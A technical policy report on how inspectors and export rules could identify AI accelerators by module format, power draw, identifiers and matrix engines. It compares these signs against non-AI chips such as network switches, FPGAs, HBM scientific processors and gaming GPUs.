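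An electronics manufacturer solders the package to a small circuit board and surrounds it with voltage regulators, which convert a supply of about 48 volts into the low voltage the chip needs. Current is power divided by voltage, so delivering 700 W takes 58 amperes at 12 V, the traditional supply inside servers, but 15 amperes at 48 V. The heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the higher voltage cuts that loss by a factor of 16.

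Metal stiffeners stop the board from bending, and connectors on its underside carry power and data. A heatsink or a cold plate (a metal block with liquid running through it) goes on top to complete the module. The manufacturer typically mounts four or eight modules on a baseboard, which links them to one another and to the server's ordinary processors.

NVIDIA has its own module format, SXM, which it has changed several times. Several other companies use OAM, an open format from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. The table compares the first version of OAM, from Meta's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules*, with a later one, from the Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*.

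| | First OAM version | OAM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Size (mm) | 102 × 165 | 102 × 170 |
| Supply voltage | 12 or 48 V | 44 to 59.5 V |
| Highest rated power | 350 W at 12 V, 700 W at 48 V | 1,000 W |
| Links to other modules | Up to 7 | Up to 7 |

AMD lists the MI355X as an OAM module that draws 1,400 W, which exceeds the power limit in the second version of the specification. Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification* describes Gaudi accelerators in the same format, and the contributors to OAM 2.0 include the Chinese companies Baidu, Inspur and H3C. An inspector therefore cannot identify a module's maker or country from its shape.

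Rubin, NVIDIA's latest accelerator, comes in two forms. Server makers can buy it as an SXM module, as in GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8*. In NVIDIA's own 72-GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, two Rubin GPUs share a board with a Vera server processor. NVIDIA says this rack is in full production.

Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies 227 kW of cooling for each rack, whereas few ordinary server racks draw more than 20 kW. Supplying 227 kW at 54 V, the voltage listed in ASRock Rack's *NVIDIA HGX Rubin Servers*, would take 4,200 amperes. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is moving to 800 V, which reduces the current to about 280 amperes.

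### Air and liquid cooling

Air carries away much less heat than the same volume of liquid. The Open Compute Project's recommended airflow works out to at most 75 litres per second for a 1,000 W module. For the MI355X, AMD specifies 2.1 litres of water and glycol per minute (0.035 litres per second), and at that flow 1,400 W warms the liquid by only about 10 °C.

The power per module that air cooling can handle has risen. Meta expected a limit of 450 W, and the Open Compute Project later put it at about 600 W in a typical server with eight modules. Lenovo Press now describes an air-cooled server with eight B200s, which draw about 1,000 W each. The reseller IT Creations lists an air-cooled server with eight 1,100 W B300s and 21 fans.

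NVIDIA has dropped air cooling for its Rubin platform. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* quotes the head of Motivair, who says liquid cooling "became mandatory" above a certain power per chip. But Motivair sells liquid cooling, and the B300 server suggests that air cooling works at higher power than many engineers once thought.

A cold plate is a sign of high power draw, but a chip with a heatsink may also draw a lot of power. The choice of cooling can also depend on the server rather than the chip. Lenovo Press says H200 modules may have either kind.

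Many OAM modules leave the silicon bare, so an inspector may be able to see the dies and memory stacks before anyone fits the heatsink. Checking later is riskier because a technician has to remove the heatsink and refit it carefully to avoid uneven pressure, which can crack bare dies.

### How power relates to computing speed

A chip's power depends on how much energy each operation takes and how many it performs:

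Power (W) = energy per operation (J) × operations per second

At full speed, the H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second while drawing 700 W, or about 0.71 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. That figure includes a share of the energy for everything else the module does, such as fetching data from memory.

Much of a chip's energy goes into charging and discharging its transistors and wires, and this energy rises with the square of the voltage. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power grows faster than speed. AMD's MI350X and MI355X both have 256 compute units, but the MI355X is about 9% faster and draws 40% more power, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI355X accelerator will reportedly consume 1,400 watts*.

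NVIDIA sells the H100 on a plain expansion card as well as in an SXM module. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists the card at 350 W, half the power of the module. The card still has 76% of the module's 16-bit speed, with 14% fewer active matrix engines.

The table compares several generations, using speeds for dense matrices.

| Accelerator | Rated power (W) | 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | Energy per 16-bit operation (pJ) | TPP | TPP per watt |
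|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 300 | 125 | 2.4 | 2,000 | 7 |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 400 | 312 | 1.3 | 4,992 | 12 |
| NVIDIA H100, SXM (2022) | 700 | 989 | 0.71 | 15,800 | 23 |
| NVIDIA H100, expansion card | 350 | 756 | 0.46 | 12,100 | 35 |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 1,000 | 2,250 | 0.44 | 36,000 | 36 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 1,400 | 2,500 | 0.56 | 60,400 | 43 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 2,300 | 4,000 | 0.58 | 140,000 | 61 |

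The power figure for Rubin comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, which reports an increase from 1,800 W. At 1,800 W, Rubin's TPP per watt would be 78.

TPP per watt has kept rising even though the energy per 16-bit operation has hardly improved since the H100 card. This is because the newest chips are disproportionately fast with shorter numbers. Rubin has a TPP of 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits, and the higher figure is used. AMD's highest TPP is at 6 bits, because the MI355X handles 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones.

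If an inspector knows only that a module draws 700 W, its total processing performance (TPP) could be about 4,700 at the V100's efficiency or about 43,000 at Rubin's. A V100-like chip would need 720 W to reach the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.a. A Rubin-like chip would need 79 W to reach that threshold and 26 W to reach the lowest one, 1,600, which is less power than many laptop processors draw.

Knowing the module's age is only of limited help in estimating the chip's speed from its rated power. The H20, which has much of its arithmetic hardware disabled, is rated at 400 W and delivers only 6 TPP per watt, less than the older V100. An inspector who knows the best efficiency available when the chip was made can therefore use rated power to set a rough upper limit on its speed, but not a useful lower limit.

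### Power in licence applications

Power draw can still help expose an implausible declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on case-by-case review for China requires applicants to state each chip's "peak power consumption at max TPP". The eligible H200 and MI325X deliver 23 and 21 TPP per watt. If an exporter declared a 1,400 W chip with a TPP just below the limit of 21,000, the ratio would be only 15, and the bureau would have good reason to ask whether the chip's actual TPP was higher.

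The rule does not define how long a peak must last, which matters because power fluctuates quickly. In the Open Compute Project's example, a module may draw twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds. The four figures that the rule names for the independent laboratory to confirm also do not include power.

### Power and the number of chips

Dividing Supermicro's 227 kW by 72 gives about 3.2 kW per Rubin GPU, including its share of the processors and switches. GIGABYTE's figure of up to 305 kW per rack also gives about 3.2 kW per GPU if it refers to the densest layout, with 96 GPUs. NVIDIA's plan for 40,000 GPUs in a 100 MW data centre gives a lower figure, 2.5 kW per GPU, even though it covers the entire site.

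ServeTheHome reports that NVIDIA expects to fit in up to 40% more GPUs by smoothing out power peaks and managing power across the system. An inspector who divided 100 MW by 3.2 kW per GPU would estimate about 31,000 GPUs, which is 9,000 too few.

### What a maker could change

The module's size, connector positions and supply voltage are conventions. OAM has already grown by 5 mm, and a company that wanted to avoid the format could design another board at modest cost. That board would still have to bring in power and remove heat, because both needs follow from the amount of arithmetic the chip does.

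However, a maker could divide the power among more modules. Four 575 W cards would draw as much as one Rubin GPU, and each would have the same rated power as NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card. They might do more arithmetic in total, because chips are more efficient at lower speeds. But a model spread over four cards has to send much more data between them, so a maker would find it harder to give up fast links between modules than any particular shape.

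### Where shape and power fail

A rule based on SXM and OAM would miss the H100 on an expansion card. Lenovo Press lists servers that hold eight of these cards, with a combined TPP of about 97,000, compared with 127,000 for eight SXM modules. The rule would also miss the boards in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks and AMD's MI300A, which AMD (2025) lists with a socket like a server processor's. Google designs its own boards for its TPUs.

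The boards in the Vera Rubin racks would be a serious omission. With two GPUs, each has a TPP of 280,000, which is more than the 253,000 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows in an entire unmonitored cluster. (If the treaty counted only 16-bit speed, it would take two boards to exceed the limit.)

Shape should produce fewer false alarms than power, because companies developed OAM specifically for accelerators, though some of these serve mainly scientific computing. Many other chips draw hundreds of watts. ASUS's *XA NR1I-E12L*, a server for Rubin GPUs, also contains two ordinary processors that can draw 350 W each, as much as the H100 card. Large network switch chips draw similar amounts. A threshold of 700 W would exclude the server processors and the RTX 5090 but would also miss the H100 card and the A100.

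### Labels, serial numbers and codes

A finished module normally carries a part number for the product and a serial number for the individual unit. OAM modules also store these numbers electronically, along with the manufacturer, date of manufacture, firmware version and rated power, and the server's management controller can read them. A technician can also read a device number over the PCIe connection and tell within seconds whether the module is an H100 or an H20, which cannot be determined by measuring the die.

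A cryptographic identity is much harder to fake than a label or stored data. Labels are easy to replace, and someone with the right tools can rewrite stored data. The maker places a secret key in each chip and certifies a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. The Open Compute Project recommends this kind of check for OAM modules but doesn't require it.

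Counting part numbers can give the wrong number of GPUs. In a Lenovo guide, one H100 part number refers to a board with eight GPUs, another to a board with four, and a third to an expansion card with one. Documents also contain mistakes. The same guide gives one version of the H100 94 GB of memory in its name and 90 GB in its specifications.

Customs codes are far too broad to identify accelerators. In the Harmonized System, the international classification of traded goods, a packaged accelerator falls under 8542.31 (processors and controllers), as does a phone processor. An accelerator mounted on a board usually falls under 8471.80 or 8473.30, which cover computer units and computer parts, including graphics cards. This is presumably why the American tariff of January 2026 also sets conditions on TPP and memory bandwidth.

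Export classifications are more specific. Entry 3A090 covers the chip, and a companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain it. But exporters usually classify their own products, and a module's classification may have little to do with how it looks. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem and ThinkAgile GPU Summary* marks NVIDIA's L4 as "Controlled" but not the A10. Both are single-width server cards with a TPP of about 2,000, and the L4 draws less power (72 W, compared with 150 W for the A10). The A10's performance density is just below the threshold of 3.2 because its die is more than twice as large.

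Unlike die size or the number of memory stacks, all these identifiers depend on the maker's honesty. A company making accelerators in secret could give them any name and sign that name with its own valid key. The identifiers are more useful than physical markers for declared products, because an inspector can open a few modules to confirm what they are and track the rest by serial number.

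## Non-AI chips that carry the same markers

Every physical marker described so far also occurs on chips that are not AI accelerators. Most of these are network chips, programmable logic, scientific processors with HBM, desktop processors made from two joined dies, or gaming graphics chips. The designers of each type had their own reason for including the feature, and that reason often helps an inspector tell the chip from an accelerator.

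### Network switches and routers

A switch chip receives data on any of its links and sends it out on any other. If one chip has too few links, the network needs several layers of chips, and each layer adds delay, cost and power use. Designers therefore fit in as many transceivers as they can, which requires a long edge and so a large die.

Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 is a single 7 nm die with 512 transceivers and more than 31 billion transistors, according to TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip*. Broadcom does not appear to have published the die's area. At the transistor density of NVIDIA's A100, also a 7 nm chip, it would be about 470 mm², but it is probably larger because transceivers pack less densely than arithmetic units. The Tomahawk 5, which TechInsights' *Broadcom BCM78900 StrataXGS Tomahawk 5 Ethernet Switch TSMC N5 HPC FinFET Process* dates to March 2023,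 doubles the Tomahawk 4's bandwidth to 51.2 trillion bits per second. That is 6,400 GB/s in each direction, 14 times the NVLink bandwidth of an H100.

An inspector who can see the edges of the die can tell a switch from an accelerator fairly easily. Memory interfaces take up most of the H100's edge, whereas a switch without external memory can use nearly all of its edge for links. But this clue is becoming less reliable, because Broadcom has split its newest switch, the Tomahawk 6, into several dies. Gazettabyte describes a core die that processes the traffic and separate chiplets for the transceivers, so an inspector looking at the core wafer would see few of the links.

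Some router chips also use HBM. Broadcom's Jericho4 connects data centres more than 100 km apart, and it has to store traffic when the network ahead is congested. The protocol it carries, which lets computers read each other's memory directly, does not tolerate lost data, according to All About Circuits. Light in a fibre takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 km, so a router that signals the sender to pause will keep receiving data for about a millisecond. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4* estimates the chip's Ethernet capacity at 25.6 trillion bits per second. At that rate, a millisecond of traffic is 3.2 GB, far more than a die can hold in its own memory.

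Router chips with HBM date back to at least 2018, when Broadcom announced the Jericho 2, which had 8 GB of it, according to The Next Platform. These chips are not necessarily rare, since one Jericho4 system can contain about 4,500 of them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Broadcom Launches Jericho Chip To Advance AI Data Center Networks*.

American export law deals with network chips by product category. The Bureau of Industry and Security told one commenter in 2023 that it had not intended its chip controls to cover telecommunications equipment or parts designed for it. A treaty inspectorate could adopt the same exemption, but it would need to verify that chips declared as router chips were in fact router chips.

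### Programmable logic

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of small logic blocks that the customer wires together by loading a configuration. Engineers use FPGAs in radar, network equipment and instruments, and to test the designs of other chips before manufacture. Testing a big design takes a lot of logic, so the makers of the largest FPGAs place several dies side by side on an interposer. Some versions add HBM for work that needs fast access to large tables or buffers. AMD's Versal HBM series, for example, has two stacks.

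FPGAs also contain columns of identical multipliers, which could look like an accelerator's compute units under a microscope. The multipliers on AMD's VH1782, a Versal HBM chip, give it a TPP of roughly 600, well below any threshold in 3A090. Customers can build more multipliers from the chip's general logic, so this figure depends on how the chip is configured. One company complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that programmable chips have no inherent calculating capability, and asked for a manual. The bureau considered writing one but decided to simplify the formula instead.

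An inspector cannot tell from the wafer or the package what an FPGA will do, because the customer configures its function after manufacture. This is less worrying because FPGAs have modest total processing performance (TPP).

### Scientific processors with HBM

Weather and fluid simulations read huge arrays of numbers and do only a little arithmetic on each number, so their speed depends on memory bandwidth even more than the speed of AI work does.

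Fujitsu's A64FX is the clearest example. The company built it for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and placed four HBM2 stacks beside the processor with 2.5D packaging. Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku CPU A64FX Realizing High Performance, High-Density Packaging, and Low Power* (2020) gives a memory bandwidth of 1,024 GB/s and a peak of 1,536 operations per clock cycle on 64-bit numbers. At its highest clock speed of 2.2 GHz:

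- Speed: 1,536 × 2.2 billion ≈ 3.4 trillion operations per second
- TPP: 3.4 × 64 ≈ 216
- Operations per byte fetched: 3.4 trillion ÷ 1.024 trillion ≈ 3.3

The H100 must perform about 300 operations per byte read from memory to keep its compute units fully used. An A64FX has roughly a third of the H100's memory bandwidth but little more than 1% of its total processing performance (TPP), so a measurement in final test would immediately tell the two apart.

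NEC's Vector Engine, a processor that applies each instruction to a long row of numbers, has six HBM stacks, as many as an H100. Intel's Xeon Max, a server processor, has four. Unusually for this group, its cores also contain matrix engines.

These are low-volume products. Fugaku's 158,976 processors used about 636,000 stacks, or about 5% of the 13 million that Chinese companies reportedly bought before the American controls of December 2024. Aurora, an American supercomputer, has 21,248 Xeon Max processors, and the largest NEC installation has several thousand Vector Engines.

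The number of non-AI chips with these markers may be shrinking. Fujitsu's next server processor, Monaka, will use ordinary DDR5 memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fujitsu flaunts massive 144-core Monaka Arm chip*. But AMD has made a server processor for Microsoft's cloud, the EPYC 9V64H, that uses HBM3 and appears to share most of its package with the MI300 accelerators, with processor cores in place of the GPU dies. It would be very hard to distinguish from those accelerators from the outside.

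Chips that are false alarms individually can still matter in large numbers. The A64FX processors in the Fugaku supercomputer have a combined TPP of 34 million, equal to about 2,200 H100s, or 136 times the unmonitored limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An inspector at the foundry could reasonably clear the A64FX, but the treaty would still require monitoring of the finished supercomputer.

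### Desktop processors made from two dies

Apple's M1 Ultra, from 2022, consists of two M1 Max laptop processors joined edge to edge, and the M3 Ultra of 2025 uses the same approach. Joining two existing dies saves Apple the cost of designing a larger one and avoids the poor yield of very big dies. For software to treat the pair as a single chip, the halves need more than 10,000 connections between them, which is too many for an ordinary circuit board.

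Like an accelerator such as the B200, the M1 Ultra has two large dies, dense wiring between them, and memory in the same package. Its memory interface is 1,024 bits wide, the same as one HBM3E stack's. But the memory is LPDDR, the type used in phones, and its contacts are much coarser than HBM's. Counting HBM interfaces would therefore exclude this chip, but looking for any dense connection between dies would not.

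### Gaming graphics chips

A graphics chip calculates the colours of millions of pixels, mostly independently of one another, so like an accelerator it gains from having more identical units. Its designers fill large dies with these units, and did so before the current demand for AI chips. Custom PC's *Nvidia Ada Lovelace GPU architecture explained* gives 754 mm² for the largest die in the RTX 2000 series, which dates from 2018. The RTX 5090's die is almost exactly the same size.

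Games also use the matrix engines. In NVIDIA's DLSS software, the game renders only some of the pixels and a neural network generates the rest. NVIDIA also promotes neural networks for drawing skin, faces and the reflection of light, and predicts that all games will eventually use AI for rendering.

The TPP of gaming cards has risen quickly as a result. The same document gives peak speeds for three generations, from which their TPP can be calculated.

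- RTX 3090 (2020): 284.7 × 8 ≈ 2,280
- RTX 4090 (2022): 660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285
- RTX 5090 (2025): 1,676 × 4 ≈ 6,700

The performance scores of the second-best cards, from the RTX 3080 to the RTX 5080, rose from about 1,900 to 3,600 over the same period. The latest generation scored 15% higher than the one before, and two more increases of that size would bring these cards to about 4,800, the threshold for 3A090.a. A fixed performance threshold therefore covers more gaming cards over time, even if no gaming card ever uses HBM.

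### How many chips each marker flags

The table compares nine chips from the five families. Broadcom and AMD do not appear to publish die areas for the chips listed, so those entries are estimates. The A64FX's die area is also an estimate. Feldman (2018), in *Fujitsu Reveals Details of Processor That Will Power Post-K Supercomputer*, reports that the chip has 8.8 billion transistors, too few to fill 500 mm² at any usual 7 nm density.

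| Chip | Logic area (mm²) | Process | HBM stacks | Interposer or bridges | Links, both directions (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5, switch (2023) | Over 600 (estimate) | 5 nm | 0 | No | 12,800 | Not applicable |
| Broadcom Jericho4, router (2025) | Over 600 (estimate) | 3 nm | Some | Yes (inferred) | 12,800 | Not applicable |
| AMD VH1782, programmable logic | Over 600 (estimate) | 7 nm | 2 | Yes | About 1,400 | About 600 |
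| Fujitsu A64FX (2020) | Under 500 (estimate) | 7 nm | 4 | Yes | About 170 | 216 |
| NEC Vector Engine (2018) | About 490 | 16 nm | 6 | Yes | About 32 | 157 |
| Intel Xeon Max 9480 (2023) | About 1,600 | Intel 7 | 4 | Yes | About 1,000 | About 3,500 |
| Apple M1 Ultra (2022) | About 860 | 5 nm | 0 | Yes | Under 100 | About 1,000 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 (2022) | 609 | 4N | 0 | No | 64 | 5,285 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (2025) | 750 | 4N | 0 | No | 128 | 6,700 |

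Suppose an inspector counts a chip as large if the logic dies in its package add up to at least 600 mm². The H100 and B200 would count as large, as would AMD's MI355X, whose eight small compute dies total 880 mm². Google's TPU v4 would not. The next table shows how many of the nine chips have each marker.

| Marker | Chips flagged | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-planar transistors | All | 9 |
| At least 600 mm² of logic | Tomahawk 5, Jericho4, VH1782, Xeon Max, M1 Ultra, RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | 7 |
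| Interposer or bridges | Jericho4, VH1782, A64FX, Vector Engine, Xeon Max, M1 Ultra | 6 |
| HBM | Jericho4, VH1782, A64FX, Vector Engine, Xeon Max | 5 |
| Links of at least 600 GB/s | Tomahawk 5, Jericho4, VH1782, Xeon Max | 4 |
| TPP of at least 4,800 | RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | 2 |
| Large logic area, interposer or bridges, and HBM together | Jericho4, VH1782, Xeon Max | 3 |

Requiring all three physical markers reduces the false alarms to three chips: the Xeon Max, the Jericho4 and the VH1782. If the estimates for the Jericho4 and the VH1782 are wrong, only the Xeon Max is left. Also requiring fast links would not remove any of the three. Requiring at least six memory stacks would exclude the Xeon Max and the VH1782, and perhaps the Jericho4, but would also exclude older accelerators such as the V100, which has four.

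Checking for an interposer adds little to checking for HBM in this test, because every chip with HBM also has an interposer or bridges. The interposer is mainly useful as an earlier sign.

All nine chips are in the table because they resemble accelerators, so these numbers are not false alarm rates. The great majority of other chips, including phone processors, would easily fail the combined test.

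The combined test and the 4,800 threshold flag no chips in common. The combined test flags a router, a programmable chip and a server processor, while the threshold flags two gaming cards. The two groups also differ greatly in volume. Four companies' AI chips take more than 90% of the scarce supply of HBM, which leaves less than 10% for all other products that use it. NVIDIA's gaming business brought in about $11 billion in fiscal 2025, which implies many millions of chips, but the company does not publish sales by model, so the share that exceeded 4,800 is unknown.

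### Whether the RTX 4090 should count

A TPP threshold that catches the RTX 4090 gives a false alarm if "AI accelerator" means a processor built mainly for AI in data centres. Under a broader definition that includes any chip fast enough for serious AI work, the RTX 4090 is an accelerator that every test based on HBM or interposers misses.

There is a good case for counting the RTX 4090, a gaming card. By TPP, 48 RTX 4090s equal the 16 H100s in the draft treaty's limit. NVIDIA lists the card with 24 GB of memory and 1,008 GB/s of bandwidth, so the 48 cards would have 1,152 GB and about 48,000 GB/s in total. The 16 H100s have 1,280 GB and about 54,000 GB/s. Although the gaming cards lack HBM, their total memory bandwidth is only about 10% lower.

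The cards can exchange data only over PCIe, at 64 GB/s per card in both directions combined, compared with 900 GB/s over NVLink on an H100. Training a large model across them would therefore be slow. This matters less for a model small enough to fit on one card, which at 16 bits per weight means fewer than 12 billion weights. The 48 cards would also draw up to 21.6 kW, nearly twice as much as the H100s.

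TPP also overstates the RTX 4090's speed in training. Training normally keeps the running sums in matrix multiplication in a 32-bit format, because rounding errors build up in 16-bit sums. With 32-bit sums, the RTX 4090 runs at half speed, performing 165 trillion operations per second on 16-bit inputs, whereas the H100's 989 trillion already assumes 32-bit sums. On this measure the H100 is six times as fast as the RTX 4090 rather than three times, and it would take 96 of the gaming cards to match 16 H100s. But NVIDIA's L40S server card, which uses the same die design, reaches about 362 trillion with 32-bit sums. The slower speed is therefore specific to the gaming product, and an inspector would not find it on the wafer.

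Some evidence shows that people use the RTX 4090 for AI, but most of it comes from companies with a commercial interest. The workstation maker Puget Systems tested the card on machine-learning software in *NVIDIA RTX4090 ML-AI and Scientific Computing Performance (Preliminary)* and was enthusiastic. Vast.ai's *RTX 4090* page lists the cards for rent at $0.06 to $2.00 an hour. Customers have little reason to rent a remote gaming card except for computing, but the page does not show how many cards are available or what customers run on them. Neither source is enough to estimate what share of RTX 4090s are used for AI.

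The American government has not consistently treated the RTX 4090 as either a data-centre chip or a gaming card. In a filing of 17 October 2023, NVIDIA (2023) listed it with the A100 and H100 among the chips that would need a licence under the new rule. Six days later the government brought the rule forward for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. The products NVIDIA named in response included the L40S but not the RTX 4090 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023), a distinction that an inspector at the foundry could not have made.

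A card's cooler might sometimes reveal its purpose. In Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, a Commerce Department official says that technical characteristics can show that an item is designed for data centres even if it isn't marketed that way. The article's example is a gaming card with a blower or a passive heatsink, which suits the airflow in a server. This evidence appears only after the card is assembled, and a cooler is easy to replace.

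PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reports that NVIDIA responded to the rule with the RTX 4090D, a version for China with a TPP below 4,800. It has 114 active compute units instead of 128, which reduces performance by 11% and gives a TPP of about 4,700 at the same clock speed.

Excluding gaming chips completely would leave a large loophole. A million RTX 4090s have the same combined TPP as about 330,000 H100s, so even if only 1% of them went into AI clusters, they would match about 3,300 H100s. Including gaming chips would put millions of consumer products under controls meant for accelerators, and most of those products would be in homes where nobody could track them. It would be more practical for a factory inspectorate to record how many of these dies the foundry makes and follow them only as far as the card maker. The inspectorate could then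 track the server cards, leave finished gaming cards alone, and investigate if the number of dies didn't match the number of declared cards.

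## Matrix engines in server processors, phones and combined chips

The treaty notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* list a large amount of HBM and specialised components for matrix multiplication as the two main signs of an AI chip. HBM is still rare outside accelerators, but gaming cards, recent phones, laptops and many server processors also have matrix engines. A definition based on the engine alone would cover all of these, so a useful one has to specify how much matrix hardware a chip must contain.

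### How the engine works

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. A matrix engine computes these sums with a grid of small circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Small memories beside the grid supply the numbers, and the grid uses each number many times after fetching it once.

Intel's version for server processors is called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). It is a block inside each processor core, which Intel describes as eight memories of 1 kilobyte each, called tiles, attached to a multiplication unit. According to WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations*, that unit is a grid of multiply-add circuits with just one operation. It multiplies two tiles and adds the result to a third. With 8-bit numbers, the sizes are:

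- First tile: 16 rows of 64 numbers
- Second tile: 64 rows of 16 numbers
- Result: 16 × 16 = 256 sums of 32 bits each, which exactly fill the third tile
- Work: 256 × 64 = 16,384 multiply-accumulates

The grid performs 1,024 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, so the operation takes 16 cycles. A single instruction starts the operation, which would otherwise take 256 of the same core's widest ordinary instructions. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers, which is why AMX handles twice as many 8-bit numbers per cycle as 16-bit ones.

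Accelerators use the same principle on a larger scale. Google's first TPU had one grid of 256 by 256 circuits, and an H100 has 528 smaller engines. Intel puts a similar block, XMX, in its graphics chips and explains both blocks in one programming guide.

### Phones and laptops

Since 2017, Apple's phone chips have included a neural engine, Apple's name for a matrix engine with some supporting circuits. Phones use these engines to improve photographs, recognise speech and unlock the screen. The processor cores could do the same work, but they would drain the battery faster, and sending the data to a server would take longer. Other equipment uses neural engines for similar reasons. AMD promotes a chip for ultrasound machines in which processor cores coordinate the scan, graphics cores handle the parallel calculations and a neural engine runs AI models efficiently.

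In laptops, Microsoft has encouraged the trend. It requires at least 40 trillion operations per second (TOPS) before a computer counts as AI-capable, according to *2025 Şubat Yapay Zeka Donanım Performans Sıralaması* (2025), a Turkish hardware ranking. The fastest laptop engines now reach about 80 TOPS on 8-bit numbers:

TPP: 80 × 8 = 640

An H100's TPP is about 25 times as high. But TPP covers every processing unit on a chip, and a laptop's graphics cores can be faster than its neural engine. Intel advertises 180 TOPS for its Panther Lake laptop chips with all the units combined, which gives a TPP of 1,440. That is 10% below the lowest threshold in 3A090, although a chip that isn't meant for data centres is exempt until its TPP reaches 4,800.

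Phones alone would make the presence of a matrix engine useless for identifying AI accelerators. Manufacturers ship more than a billion phones a year. If half of them have a neural engine, testing for an engine would flag about 19 phone chips for each of the 26 million high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES expects in 2027.

### Server processors

Server processors have traditionally passed AI work to GPUs, which do much more in parallel (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives two reasons to do the work on the processor instead: moving data between chips causes delays, which matter when a user is waiting for an answer, and software that uses a separate accelerator is harder to write. CSET reports that the Korean company Naver has replaced NVIDIA GPUs with Intel's Xeon processors for some applications.

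Intel's Xeon 6980P is one of the largest processors with AMX. Supermicro's *CPU Information* lists it with 128 cores, a base clock of 2.0 GHz and a top speed of 3.2 GHz with all cores active. AMX performs 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle (1,024 multiply-accumulates, counted as two operations each). A published test (OmoriYu, 2025) supports this figure. It gives a theoretical speed of 3,482 billion operations per second for one core, which is 1,024 operations per cycle at 3.4 GHz. This matches the rate for 16-bit numbers, which doubles at 8 bits.

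- Speed at 2.0 GHz: 128 × 2,048 × 2.0 billion ≈ 524 trillion operations per second
- TPP at 2.0 GHz: 524 × 8 ≈ 4,200
- TPP at 3.2 GHz: 839 × 8 ≈ 6,700

The TPP reaches 4,800 at about 2.3 GHz, so the chip's legal status depends on which clock speed the exporter uses. At 2.0 GHz it would fall under 3A090.b, provided its logic dies total less than about 2,600 mm² (outside estimates are around 2,300). An exporter could then use the notification procedure for weaker data-centre chips. At 3.2 GHz it would fall under 3A090.a and need a full licence.

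Both speeds may be wrong, because processors slow down when their matrix engines are busy, to limit power and heat. KitGuru's *Intel's new Xeon 600 processors confirmed to clock up to 4.9GHz* gives separate AMX speeds for the Xeon 698X, a workstation processor. Its base clock is normally 2.0 GHz but falls to 1.1 GHz under AMX. Its maximum AMX clock falls from 4.2 GHz to 2.0 GHz as more cores become active. With the 86 cores listed in Intel's *Performance Index*, the TPP varies almost fourfold depending on which AMX speed is used.

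| Clock used for the Xeon 698X | GHz | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| AMX base | 1.1 | 1,550 |
| AMX maximum with many cores active | 2.0 | 2,820 |
| AMX maximum with few cores active | 4.2 | 5,920 |

The last figure is unrealistic because the 86 cores cannot all run at 4.2 GHz at once. The 2.0 GHz figure seems the most sensible, because the rule is based on the highest theoretical speed and the chip can presumably reach 2.0 GHz with every core working. If the 6980P slowed to 1.1 GHz under AMX, its base-clock TPP would be only about 2,300.

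CSET notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security has not said which clock speed to use. CSET uses the advertised all-core speed where there is one and the base clock otherwise, and on that basis found 13 Xeon processors that appeared to need at least a notification before export to China. The entry's list of chip types does not mention general-purpose processors, but the list is not exhaustive, and CSET concludes that a processor above the thresholds is covered even if the bureau never intended it.

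The makers' export documents do not settle the question. Intel updated its export figures in September 2026, and AMD (2026) published a list for its EPYC server processors in April, but both use an older measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. That measure counts only floating-point arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it leaves out AMX, which works on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

Retail listings give export classifications for some processors with AMX. Concero lists the Xeon Silver 4509Y under 5A992C, and Apollo Office Systems lists the Xeon Max 9480 under 5A992CN3 (the "N3" is apparently a company code). Entry 5A992 covers mass-market products with encryption. Since 2023 it has included a separate paragraph, 5A992.z, for products that also meet the 3A090 thresholds, but neither listing uses it. Leaving it out is clearly correct for the small Silver processor. The Max 9480 would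 meet the thresholds at its highest clock but not at its base clock. Intel launched it months before the 2023 rule, so the listing may be out of date.

If the controls apply to server processors, CSET expects American companies to sell versions in China with the matrix extensions disabled. Intel did something similar with its 2021 desktop processors, turning off an advanced arithmetic feature first with a software update and later with a permanent hardware change.

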